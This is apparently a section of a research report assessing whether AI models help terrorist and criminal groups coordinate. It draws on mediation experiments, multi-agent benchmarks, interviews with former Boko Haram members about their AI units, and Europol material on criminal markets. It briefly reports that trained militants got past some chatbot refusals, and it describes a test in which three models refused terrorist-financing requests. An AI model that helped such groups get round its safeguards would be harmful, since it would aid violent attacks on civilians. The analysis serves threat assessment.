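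Disputes leave more room for improvement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, always played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some disputes were mediated by GPT-5, some by an untrained human volunteer, and some had no mediator.

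| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| Nobody | 59 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58.0% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI mediator did calm the sellers down, at least by another model's ratings of the emotion in their messages. It also suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. One suggestion was that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. When the two sides cared about different things, so that a trade could benefit both, AI-mediated disputes tended to produce more total value than human-mediated ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

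Models are good at proposing terms, but there is only weak evidence that they bring about agreements that would otherwise have failed. Even when a mediator finds a trade that both sides should like, an angry seller may still reject it.

None of these experiments asked a model to vouch for a stranger, vet a candidate or make anybody keep a promise. The closest evidence comes from *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), which tested a system that talks with people to prepare them for mediation. The system raised participants' ratings of their own trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and its average error in predicting their preferences was about 36 percent smaller than the mediators'. The study did not test whether anybody's trust was justified.

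### Teams of AI agents

How well AI agents coordinate matters for two of the three routes. In one, a person who uses agents in place of accomplices may need several of them to divide a job. In the other, separate groups might each send an agent to deal with the others.

The early findings were discouraging. In "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined records of more than 1,600 runs from seven popular systems for running teams of agents. As *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, they sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings:

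- faults in the design of the system, such as ambiguous instructions or unclear roles;
- misalignment between agents, such as conflicting objectives or different beliefs about how far the work had got;
- inadequate checking of the results.

A human manager would recognise all three failures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes an argument that better models alone will not remove them, because even capable individuals fail in a badly structured organisation. A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for one failure because causes can interact.

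In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of agents scored only about 6 percent overall, whether the setting was easy, medium or hard. They did better when one agent could start a job and another could finish it a little later than when several had to act at the same moment. On building tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7 percent of the available reward, and no other language model earned more than 2 percent.

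*AgentWorld* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models, which succeeded on 50 to 100 percent of survival tasks but only 0 to 50 percent of tasks that required close coordination. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, but came third of the four in overall success.

Willingness to help can be a problem too, even among copies of the same model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten agents together for 20 rounds in a setting where they lost nothing by helping. Groups of OpenAI's o3 agents achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while groups of o3-mini, a weaker model, achieved 50 percent. Across eight models, general ability had no clear relation to performance, but eight models are too few to rule one out. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gave agents hidden-profile tasks and found that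 they too failed to pool what they knew.

Putting one agent in charge does not reliably solve this. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of agents write market reports on 43 laptops. For each laptop, one team had a manager agent that could send work back for revision and another had none. The teams without a manager wrote clearer, more useful reports. Agachan and colleagues attribute the gap to the revisions. A manager that could verify the work improved it, but one that could only offer opinions made it worse.

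These scores probably understate what agents could do by December 2026. *AgentWorld* tested small models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and o3 dates from 2025. But teamwork may be improving more slowly than METR's time horizons, because general ability is only weakly linked to cooperation.

Poor teamwork among agents may not hold back a single user much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 finding by Xu and colleagues that one agent with the same tools and information often does as well as a team, or better, at much lower cost. If one agent can do the whole job, the user doesn't have to coordinate several. Groups that each insist on using their own agent would still have to coordinate them.

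### What changes when members fear each other

The main objection to applying these findings to covert groups is that participants in experiments do not fear informers or betrayal. Most of them came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the groups choosing a job candidate, a bad partner could at most cost each member a $1.50 bonus. The professionals at Procter & Gamble had more at stake, but they shared an employer and had no reason to fear that a colleague might have them arrested.

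The experimenters had also done much of the relationship work before the groups met. Córdova and colleagues vetted participants by accepting only people whose approval rate on Prolific exceeded 97.5 percent. They then excluded 42 of 186 groups because a member never cast a final vote. Ju and Aral excluded 83 human pairs in which one partner did not finish. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of how people work together, but a covert group has good reason to worry about partners who disappear halfway through, and the exclusions remove them from the data.

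The Procter & Gamble finding applies best to malicious actors. A person working alone with a model does not have to trust a colleague, so fear of colleagues does not reduce the gain. But that gain came from individual work, so it is better evidence that a model can replace colleagues than that it can help them coordinate.

A model should also be able to handle information for a group whose members distrust each other, because distrust does not make a summary or a translation less accurate. The benefit to the group is less certain. In the hidden-profile experiments, the model prompted people to share what they had kept to themselves. Reuter's bookmakers protected themselves by telling their employees little, and a facilitator that drew everything out would remove that protection. Groups might still benefit without disclosing much more. Private facilitators improved decisions as much as public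 ones, although members with private facilitators did not reveal significantly more of the key facts than members with no facilitator. However, the experiment was too small to rule out an increase, and the private facilitators could still read the whole discussion.

Fear also changes what the model should be compared with. A lawful group can hire a professional facilitator if it can afford one. A covert group that hires one adds a person who could inform on it, so its realistic alternative to a model is often no facilitator at all. Córdova and colleagues made that comparison. A model might therefore be worth more to a covert group than to a lawful one, provided that the members trust the model and whoever runs it.

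That condition is harder to meet in bargaining. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment could see how much each side cared about each issue, which wary parties would probably hide or misstate. A group would also be unwise to accept a mediator supplied by its counterpart, since the facilitators in the charity experiment shifted real money while the participants thought well of them. Those facilitators did not increase agreement, but that is weak evidence about hostile parties, who would start much further apart than volunteers choosing between good causes.

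These experiments offer no findings that would hold for vouching, vetting or enforcing. Criminals earn trust by sacrificing or risking something, and a model has nothing of its own to lose. Even if a model caught every contradiction in a candidate's story, the members would still have to decide whether to believe a candidate whose story was consistent, because a competent informer's story would be consistent too.

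## Help inside one organisation: the evidence from armed groups

The experiments on lawful groups measured what a model adds, but their participants had little to fear from each other. The fullest evidence on violent groups comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted them for her study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026. The interviews describe real operations but do not measure what a model adds. They bear on the most ordinary of the three routes, help inside one organisation.

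### The movement and the witnesses

Boko Haram's insurgency began in 2009. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million. Since 2016 the movement has had two rival factions: the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's international network, and a group known as JAS. UNIDIR's *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024) reports that the two operate in significantly different ways.

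Both factions had a command structure long before they had chatbots. ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes field commanders with around 400 fighters each, a police service in each faction, and networks of relatives and friends who supply information. Command is looser in JAS, which lets its units finance themselves through crime, according to allAfrica's *Boko Haram's Resurgence Deepens Complex Security Crisis in Nigeria, Chad, Others*. Unlike people plotting in a city watched by police, both factions can assemble and train in their own camps, though they still have to hide their plans from the army.

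HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. With about two interviews per person, she had a chance to revisit their accounts, but the evidence still comes from 27 witnesses. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who, ADF Magazine notes, were last involved in 2024. Such people seldom talk to researchers. Juelich told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that it still took a lot of trust-building even though she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

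Published accounts differ on when the interviews took place. France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The period they describe is less in doubt. It runs from 2023 through 2024, with a little evidence from 2025. The models involved, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, were therefore much weaker than those of December 2026.

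### AI units and the chain of command

Former members of both factions said their side had set up dedicated AI units. ASIS International reports that the units had five to 20 people. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* adds that the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers. The units queried the models, turned the output into advice for commanders, and trained others. They also managed the accounts and the paid subscriptions.

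Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent back the answer. Juelich said in the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) that access began with mid-level commanders. The factions had similar rules for phones and the internet, because they rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers.

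This is close to the dilemma that Shapiro described in earlier terrorist groups. A fighter with his own access could get an answer immediately, but his leaders would then have given a phone and a capable adviser to somebody they distrust. They preferred control and accepted the delay. In Boko Haram, the adviser seems to have become one more thing that units had to ask their superiors for, although one might have expected a cheap adviser to make small units more independent.

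The arrangement also creates coordination work. Somebody has to relay each question accurately and judge whether the answer suits conditions that have only been described to the model. Commanders with hundreds of fighters each could easily end up waiting for a team of at most 20, and the value of advice during a fight would depend on how quickly it arrived.

Much of the know-how came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described repeated visits by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. One visit brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former member recalled in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* that the trainers "assembled the top people in a room" and used a projector. The trainers also brought laptops, helped to set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. JAS received training through other jihadist contacts.

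Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI is spreading through the same channels that earlier spread weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If so, the group needed a good deal of human coordination before AI could help it. People had to cross borders, reach the camps and persuade commanders to listen, which was possible because the Islamic State and ISWAP already had dealings. A new group without such contacts could still open a chatbot, but it would have to work out for itself how to make use of it.

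The training taught several people in each unit to use the models, so each unit kept that ability when one of them died or defected. Trained users also got past some of the models' refusals, which is why Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against organised groups as well as isolated users.

This is the most reliable part of the study. A former commander would know at first hand whether an AI unit existed, who belonged to it and who was allowed a laptop. He could remember details like these, or that there was a projector, without understanding why an attack succeeded. The witnesses also came from two rival factions and described similar arrangements.

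### Technical advice and better coordination

The group set up a unit for AI, but that does not show that AI improved how its members worked together. Most of the uses former members described were technical, and technical advice can make an attack deadlier without changing how the group coordinates.

In the best-known example, ISWAP members who had seen motorcycles jump in a film used AI to learn how to jump them over the trenches that the Nigerian army dug around its bases. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The group eventually used the technique in an attack. The model supplied know-how about motorcycles, but the group organised the practice in the usual way.

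Other uses bear on coordination more directly, though often only by a further step.

| Reported use | What the model supplied | Possible effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and maintaining seized equipment | Technical advice | Fewer requests to experts elsewhere |
| Crossing trenches | Technical advice | Little or none |
| Choosing the size of a force | Tactical advice | Fewer people to assemble and direct |
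| Adjusting tactics during an attack | Tactical advice | Quicker changes of plan, if the answer comes in time |
| Reviewing an attack afterwards | Analysis of what went wrong | Lessons that several commanders can share |

A model can replace some of the exchanges involved in passing on know-how, one of the eight tasks of coordination. When fighters captured unfamiliar equipment in the past, they had to contact people in the wider network, then wait for a reply or for a trainer to visit. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that the new rule was to bring the item back to camp, where commanders asked a model. This is substitution on a small scale, because the model made some exchanges with distant experts unnecessary rather than helping the group and those experts work together better.

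The strongest claim about coordination itself comes from a former fighter, who told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 fighters because it had the numbers, and lost 60. "With the help of AI", the fighter said, the group learned that sending only 20 sometimes made sense, and learned more about well-coordinated attacks.

The group may have learned the lesson from the model, but 60 deaths are also a reason to reconsider a plan, and an experienced commander could have given the same advice. Fewer casualties would not be evidence of better coordination either, because a force of 20 that lost 30 percent of its fighters, as the force of 200 did, would have six deaths instead of 60 without fighting any better. A force of 20 is also easier to coordinate, since there are fewer people to brief, move and keep quiet.

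At most, the model gave advice about coordination, and people then chose the 20, told them the plan and led them. In the hidden-profile experiments, by contrast, the model took part in the group's discussion and prompted particular members to speak. None of Juelich's published examples shows a model assigning fighters to tasks, keeping a schedule or settling a quarrel between commanders. Former members mentioned logistics, where a model might well help with timing, but they gave much less detail about it than about weapons and tactics.

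According to HSToday, the study does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a line from the study that seems to go further, stating that parallel improvements made possible complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". But this compares several improvements with just one, so it leaves open what the group could have done without AI.

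### How far the recollections can be trusted

The study also does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities. Former members repeatedly described practical gains, but a participant's belief that a tool helped is weak evidence that it did. For example, the volunteers who divided a charity budget liked their AI facilitator even though it had not significantly increased their agreement.

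People looking back on a success tend to give too much credit to the last thing they tried, which makes AI's contribution harder to judge. ISWAP's armed drones are an example. Juelich regards them as a capability that was new to the faction, though not to warfare, and her interviewees said that AI had played a crucial role. They also said that the faction had already experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received help from abroad. AI may have supplied what the group still lacked, or the earlier work may have brought the group so close that almost any competent adviser could have helped it finish.

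Those other sources of help are also the baseline for premise 4, that models help more than existing tools do. Juelich told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA, that jihadists had long drawn on the internet and on foreign and home-grown experts. She considered the chatbot's step-by-step instructions and answers to specific questions new. These features make a gain in speed quite plausible, especially where the alternative was to wait for a trainer. They are weaker evidence of better quality, because a visiting expert can inspect the equipment and correct a mistake as it happens.

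The models also made mistakes. Former members knew that the answers could be false, and one said they still had to "supplement with our brain". They told Juelich of deaths in experiments that followed AI instructions, but it is unclear whether the instructions were wrong or people carried them out incorrectly. Members saw their shortage of technical experts as the main limit on what they could get from AI. Without such experts, a group cannot easily tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct, and its members may blame bad luck for failures that wrong answers caused.

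The witnesses were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, the people allowed to use AI. They are well placed to describe the units, but not to judge how much of the movement the units reached. A foot soldier might have noticed no change, or might have noticed that orders improved without knowing why.

Two outside experts gave some weight to the interviews. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that they supported what his own research had begun to uncover. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner, thought that such evidence was "not perfect" alone but could become very valuable alongside other information. AI companies hold some of that information in records that could show when the units' accounts were active and what their users asked, which would test the testimony about AI use. The records would not show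 what happened in the field, and Juelich warned that even when a group visibly grows stronger, there are too many other possible causes to say clearly that AI is responsible.

### The sceptics' case before and after July 2026

Before Juelich's study appeared, many specialists doubted that AI had changed much for terrorists beyond propaganda. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out these doubts. The brief is undated, but it almost certainly predates Juelich's findings, because it uses figures from 26 May 2026 and does not mention her. It quotes an earlier assessment's view that claims in this field often rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios" rather than on anything terrorists are known to have done.

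Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups prefer methods that already work, because a failed experiment can kill members, waste scarce money or expose the network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the previous decade. AI can make planning more efficient by organising existing information and fitting it to a user's question. But advanced operations also need trust, coordination, secrecy, money and experience, and Byman and Subrahmanian conclude that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". They expect lower-level actors to become modestly more competent.

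Juelich's study answers one of these doubts fairly well. It documents an active armed organisation using AI in planning, fighting and review over about two years. Reports of operational use already existed. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises work by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Juelich added evidence that an organisation had built routines around the tools. This also counts against the expectation that such groups adopt new technology slowly, although Boko Haram did choose the sort of technology that CSIS predicted, commercial products that anyone could buy.

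Juelich largely accepts that the gains are mainly in efficiency. In September 2026 Byman, who called her research "groundbreaking", asked her and the terrorism scholar Tricia Bacon whether AI was doing more than making groups perhaps 20 percent better at what they already did. Bacon thought the change was largely incremental, with some groups improving by 5 or 10 percent, maybe 20, in some activities. Juelich agreed that for now there are mostly "compounding efficiency gains". Klein reached a similar view after reading the study. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), he calls AI a "force multiplier" that improves existing tactics but does not create new forms of terrorism.

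Nobody has measured these percentages, but small gains at every stage of an operation can combine to have a considerable effect on its outcome. If an operation has five necessary and independent stages, and AI raises the chance of success at each by 10 percent, the operation's overall chance of success rises by about 61 percent (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). If the gain is 5 percent per stage, the overall chance rises by about 28 percent. This calculation assumes that every stage improves, whereas Bacon spoke of gains in only some areas. Juelich also worries that gradual progress may enable a group to solve a problem that had previously stopped it.

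The evidence from Nigeria supports CSIS's view on organisational infrastructure. The factions already had commanders who could order fighters to use an AI's answers, camps in which to practise, and foreign allies who could send trainers. Their use of AI depended on this structure, so the case is evidence about adoption by an existing hierarchy. It makes some uplift to coordination plausible, especially in passing on know-how and learning from failed attacks, but it doesn't show how much, or indicate that poor coordination had been holding the group back.

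### Why other groups may differ

Al-Shabaab, the jihadist group in Somalia, also has an established hierarchy, but it seems to have made less use of AI. Bacon, who had recently returned from Mogadishu, gave two reasons. First, American air strikes had reached an unprecedented pace, and the group restricted phone and internet use for fear of detection. Second, it was trying to spread drone skills that some members had learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and any organisation finds it hard to absorb two new technologies at once. Bacon cautioned that she did not know everything al-Shabaab was doing, and that the same pressure might push it towards AI.

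Existing skill can also make AI less appealing. Al-Shabaab already produced propaganda in four main languages and had little need of a model for this. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, which wanted to reach new audiences, used AI more often to produce material in additional languages. A model helps most when a group lacks the people for something it wants to do, so evidence from one well-organised movement may overstate the gain for another that already has those people.

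AI could change new groups more than it has changed existing ones. All the organisations that Bacon compared had settled ways of working before they started using chatbots, and they fitted the chatbots into those. A group that forms with AI available might design its division of labour around what models do well and recruit fewer specialists, or it might never acquire experienced commanders like those who decided which answers to act on in Boko Haram. Bacon considers the effect on new groups the big open question about whether AI will revolutionise terrorism.

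## Help between separate groups and between strangers

The foreign trainers who taught ISWAP to use chatbots came through the faction's existing relationship with the Islamic State, so in that case cooperation between groups spread the use of AI. In brokerage, AI would instead create cooperation between groups that had none. This is the route closest to the worry about three groups in three countries. How well it would work depends partly on how such groups find and trust each other now.

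### How armed groups cooperate

Kempkey and colleagues base part of their argument on a typology by the terrorism scholar Assaf Moghadam, who distinguishes four types of cooperation between armed groups.

| Type | What the partners do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Exchange goods or services, once or regularly, and stay fully independent | The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka sold arms to other groups |
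| Tactical cooperation | Work together for as long as their interests overlap | Deposed Baathists and jihadists in Iraq opposed the American-led occupation after 2003 |
| Strategic alliance | Share know-how and resources for a long time, but keep separate commands | Al-Qaeda and al-Shabaab |
| Merger | Unite their commands, fighters and resources | Al-Qaeda and Egyptian Islamic Jihad |

Alliances and mergers need a shared ideology and much trust. Transactions need far less of either, and even groups with opposed beliefs make them. Moghadam counted Boko Haram's 2015 pledge of allegiance to the Islamic State as a kind of transaction, in which a group offers support and gets to use a famous name. By 2023 the Islamic State's network was sending trainers, so a transaction can grow into closer cooperation.

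Mergers can also fail. Two Egyptian jihadist groups merged in 1980, but after President Anwar Sadat's assassination the following year, they split over who should lead them. A model could have translated or scheduled for them without settling that dispute. The four types also leave out much informal contact. *Nexus of Global Jihad* (Moghadam, 2017) describes "networked cooperation", which involves informal actors and occurs alongside the ties between organisations.

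Moghadam's *Why Terrorist Actors Cooperate* summarises research that links cooperation to longer-lived and more violent groups. Cooperation need not be the cause, since stronger groups may also attract more partners. But if it does bring these benefits, something must be stopping groups from cooperating more.

In *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, Bacon (2017) finds that groups looking for allies abroad struggle to make credible promises. No court can enforce their agreements, so partners need a reputation for honesty or a "shadow of the future", an expectation of further dealings that makes cheating unprofitable. Bacon adds that terrorist groups are suspicious by nature, sometimes refuse to give up independence for security, and may attract more counterterrorism pressure by allying. An infiltrator in one group can also learn about its partners. Such dangers may explain why Peru's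 Shining Path mostly refused to work with other terrorist organisations. Nearly all of these obstacles hinder cooperation rather than coordination.

### How criminal markets let strangers trade

Dark-web markets, which people reach through anonymising software, let criminals trade without knowing each other's identities and give them some protection against being cheated. On a typical market, buyers rate sellers after each purchase, so a seller who cheats loses customers. The market holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive, and a moderator settles disputes.

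Both sides do have to trust the people who run the market. Suppose an administrator takes a 5 percent commission on sales of $1 million a month, or $50,000, and holds $500,000 in escrow at any one time. If the administrator expects the market to last another 20 months, the future commissions are worth $1 million, which is more than the administrator would gain by stealing the escrow. If the administrator expects it to last only eight months, they are worth $400,000, and stealing the escrow is more profitable. The police can therefore damage trust in a market without acting against it directly, by making its administrators expect it to close soon.

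Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Markets now close sooner, mistrust among users is widespread, and "exit scams", in which administrators vanish with their users' money, are endemic. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp Market, which had more than 600,000 users and had handled at least €250 million in sales. Two other large markets shut down shortly afterwards, possibly because their administrators preferred taking the money to risking a seizure. But new markets keep opening. BlackOps, for example, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had almost 64,000 by the end of November.

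Other arrangements let strangers work together rather than just trade. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. The two sides typically split each payment 80 to 20, according to Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2026). A standard split removes most of the bargaining, and online forums help with recruiting and vetting. These arrangements predate capable language models, so a model's contribution should be measured by what it adds to them.

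The same assessment covers 731 criminal networks of all kinds and shows little sign of a large unmet demand for partners. More than a third of the networks have no relationship with any other. Those that cooperate often have long-standing partners, and Europol finds that networks generally prefer to keep control of their own business. A network that doesn't want to cooperate would have little use for a model that could find partners. However, some networks may work alone because partners are dangerous or hard to find, and the survey cannot show how many would work with others if it were easier.

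Some evidence links cooperation to survival among criminal networks. Of the 821 networks that Europol listed in 2024, 198 were still on the list two years later. The 198 were more likely to work with others than the networks that had dropped off, but they were also larger, older and more hierarchical, any of which could explain their survival.

Personal contact still seems to matter in organised crime. Members of an Albanian network regularly travelled to Ecuador to negotiate cocaine deals, although they could have negotiated by phone. About 5 percent of the 731 networks have some link to terrorism, but these links tend to be sporadic and between individuals rather than groups.

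### The case for AI as a go-between

Against this background, Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI could help separate groups work together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The barriers between groups are lower than people commonly assume, because groups already make exchanges without sharing an ideology.
2. Three things hold back further cooperation: the risk of exposure, the difficulty of verifying a partner, and the difficulty of finding a compatible one.
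3. AI reduces all three. It could also notice where two groups' plans would work better if synchronised, or where each has an ability that the other lacks.
4. AI could automate routine messages and logistics. A state could then build up proxies, armed groups that act on its behalf, without the decades of personal contact that such networks have required.
5. Groups would therefore attempt more attacks, succeed more often and cause more harm when they did.

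Kempkey and colleagues support the first step with a study of Indonesian terrorist networks in which operational leaders were more central than ideological ones. This suggests that a shared ideology is less important than it seems. But the evidence also counts against the step, because the strongest ties in those networks were personal relationships, which are harder for a model to supply than an ideological text.

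The argument depends most on the third step, which has the least support. Kempkey and colleagues rely on secure communications to reduce exposure, but groups already have encrypted messaging apps. They propose no way to verify a partner. Their suggestion about finding partners is more plausible, since a model can read posts in many languages and compare what people offer with what others want. But covert groups do not publish their plans and weaknesses. To be matched, they would have to reveal them to whoever ran the matching service, who would then know more about each group than most of its members do.

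Iran, the example for the fourth step, spent four decades training, equipping and funding its network of allied forces. A model that automates messages provides none of that support. However, a single useful proxy can take much less time to create than the whole network. Hezbollah, which Iran helped to assemble from several Lebanese factions, emerged within a few years of the 1979 revolution.

States without such a network can already hire criminals, which requires neither AI nor decades of waiting. Europol reports that "hybrid threat actors", a term that includes people working for hostile states, increasingly use cybercriminals as proxies. The criminals treat them like any other customer, and some do not know whom they are working for. Hired gangs are less loyal than long-standing allies, however, and of little use for holding territory.

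Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely AI-enabled coordination is to increase the frequency of attempted catastrophic attacks by non-state actors, the share of attempts that succeed, and the harm done by those that do. They separately rate AI-assisted planning, which covers one person planning alone with a chatbot.

| | Coordination, near term | Coordination, future | Planning, near term | Planning, future |
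|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
| Success rate | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable |
| Severity | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |

The phrases come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to tie words to probabilities. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, "a realistic possibility" about 40 to 50 percent, and "likely or probable" about 55 to 75 percent. So even in the future, Kempkey and colleagues do not think AI-enabled coordination is more likely than not to raise any of the three. They have low confidence in these ratings and moderate confidence in the ratings for planning.

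The ratings also cover only the direction of a change, so a 45 percent chance that the success rate rises could refer to a rise too small to notice. They also assume that the groups can get sufficiently capable AI. Multiplying the three probabilities together would be a mistake because they are not independent. A model that did bring groups together would probably raise all three quantities at once.

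Kempkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI will greatly help separate groups coordinate in the near term. Distrust, ideology and competition would still divide groups even if AI removed the technical obstacles to working together. Successful coordination needs sustained relationships, which AI cannot yet replace, and groups that combine different abilities in one attack must work together more closely than they would in a transaction. Kempkey and colleagues also say that nobody has yet observed AI enabling a kind of coordination that was previously infeasible.

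Most cases that observers have reported so far involve people helping groups obtain or use AI, rather than AI connecting people with each other. The visits to ISWAP are one example. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Aguilar Antonio, 2025) gives another, describing Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels as relying on "technological brokers" to set up AI tools for them. These cases do not show that AI can't connect people in this way, but they are no evidence that it has begun to.

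### Checking strangers and forging credentials

The future ratings can be right only if something helps groups verify strangers, since encrypted messaging is already available and has not been enough. A model could help by comparing a candidate's story with public records, old messages and photographs. But the same model could invent a story and produce fake records and photographs to support it.

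An invented example shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose that 50 genuine candidates and 50 impostors approach a group. The group's check passes 90 percent of the genuine candidates and 20 percent of the impostors, so the group accepts 45 genuine people and 10 impostors, and 82 percent of those accepted are genuine. If AI improves the forgeries so that 60 percent of impostors pass, the genuine share falls to 60 percent. If easier forgery also attracts 200 impostors instead of 50, it falls to 27 percent. To get back to 82 percent with 200 impostors, the group would need a check that passed only 5 percent of them and still passed 90 percent of the genuine candidates.

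So AI can help strangers trust each other only if it improves checking faster than forgeries improve in quality and grow in number. Otherwise, it leaves them with less reason to trust each other than they had before.

*AI-Age Terrorist Financing* (Blazakis, 2026), a briefing for the British think tank RUSI, reports that people have tried to get past identity checks at financial technology companies using deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images and recordings. *Algorithms of evasion* (Arnold, 2026) warns that states such as North Korea and Iran could use AI to mass-produce fraudulent documents and overwhelm existing checks. As part of the defence, it recommends that banks use AI to look for inconsistencies in trade documents.

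Covert groups are worse placed than banks to deal with forgeries. They have no office to ask about a candidate's criminal record or loyalty, as a bank can ask a government office whether it issued a passport. One impostor may also be enough to destroy a small group, whereas a bank can absorb some fraud. And even a perfect detector of forgeries would not expose a real smuggler whom the police have persuaded to inform.

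Easy forgery should matter less for the costly signals that Gambetta describes, at least when criminals give them in person. Committing a crime in front of the other party is still just as convincing, but a video of the crime is weaker evidence once anybody can generate one. AI might therefore push wary groups back towards meeting face to face, which would make distant partnerships harder.

A defender of the argument can reply that strangers do not need credentials to do business. A buyer who has received ten good deliveries has a reason to order an eleventh, whoever the seller is, and escrow protects the buyer even on the first order. This is a good reply for drugs or stolen data. Dark-web trade works because of repeat business and escrow, so better forgeries need not end it.

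AI can interfere with the moderators and reviews that these markets rely on. A moderator deciding whether goods arrived will look at messages and pictures, and either side can now use AI to fabricate both. Sellers can also use AI to write fake reviews that inflate their ratings, although if a market accepts reviews only from paying customers, each fake review costs at least the market's commission. A model could also help moderators read more disputes and spot copied reviews, so the net effect on markets is uncertain.

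Reputation and escrow work much less well for a joint attack. The groups may need to act together only once, so they have no earlier deliveries to judge each other by and no future trade to lose if they cheat. Escrow can return a payment, which doesn't help someone who has been arrested. The groups could build up a record through smaller deals first, but this takes time and creates more evidence. Such a record also protects better against cheats than against informers, because an undercover officer can deliver exactly what was ordered.

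In one case from 2015, a French far-right extremist offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for weapons and explosives. Kempkey and colleagues recount that the serviceman alerted Ukraine's security service, which let the purchase go ahead and arrested the buyer at the Polish border in May 2016. The buyer had planned 15 attacks. An escrow service would have released the money to the seller, since the buyer received the weapons and explosives he had asked for.

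Fundraising between strangers requires less trust, because a deceived donor usually loses only the donation. Blazakis expects language models to help terrorist groups write appeals suited to different audiences and invent cover stories for false charities. In a limited test, Blazakis asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for Hamas fundraising material and, supposedly for a novel, for ideas about laundering drug money. All three models refused both requests. Blazakis points out that real fundraisers would be more likely to pose as a humanitarian charity. The refusals therefore show only that the simplest, openly illicit requests fail.

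Blazakis acknowledges that there are few confirmed examples of AI-enabled terrorist financing so far, and most of the briefing's argument is projection. Forgery could also hurt terrorist groups' fundraising. If a model can write a convincing appeal for a group, it can write one for a swindler who pretends to represent the group and keeps the money. Donors who learn of such frauds may give less, or give only to people they know.

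### One organiser and many recruits

Groups need far less trust to hire a stranger for a single task than to form an alliance. Europol describes four roles in what police call violence-as-a-service. An instigator orders an attack from a distance, a recruiter finds a perpetrator to carry it out, and an enabler provides the logistics. The perpetrators are increasingly minors whom recruiters approach through social media and messaging apps, and the networks treat these young recruits as disposable.

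Only 6 percent of the 731 networks are known to exploit young people, but each of those networks may involve many young people. ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) reports on a Europol task force that has worked against violence-as-a-service since April 2025. By June 2026 its members had made nearly 300 arrests and identified more than 1,500 people linked to such crimes, along with more than 15,000 online accounts.

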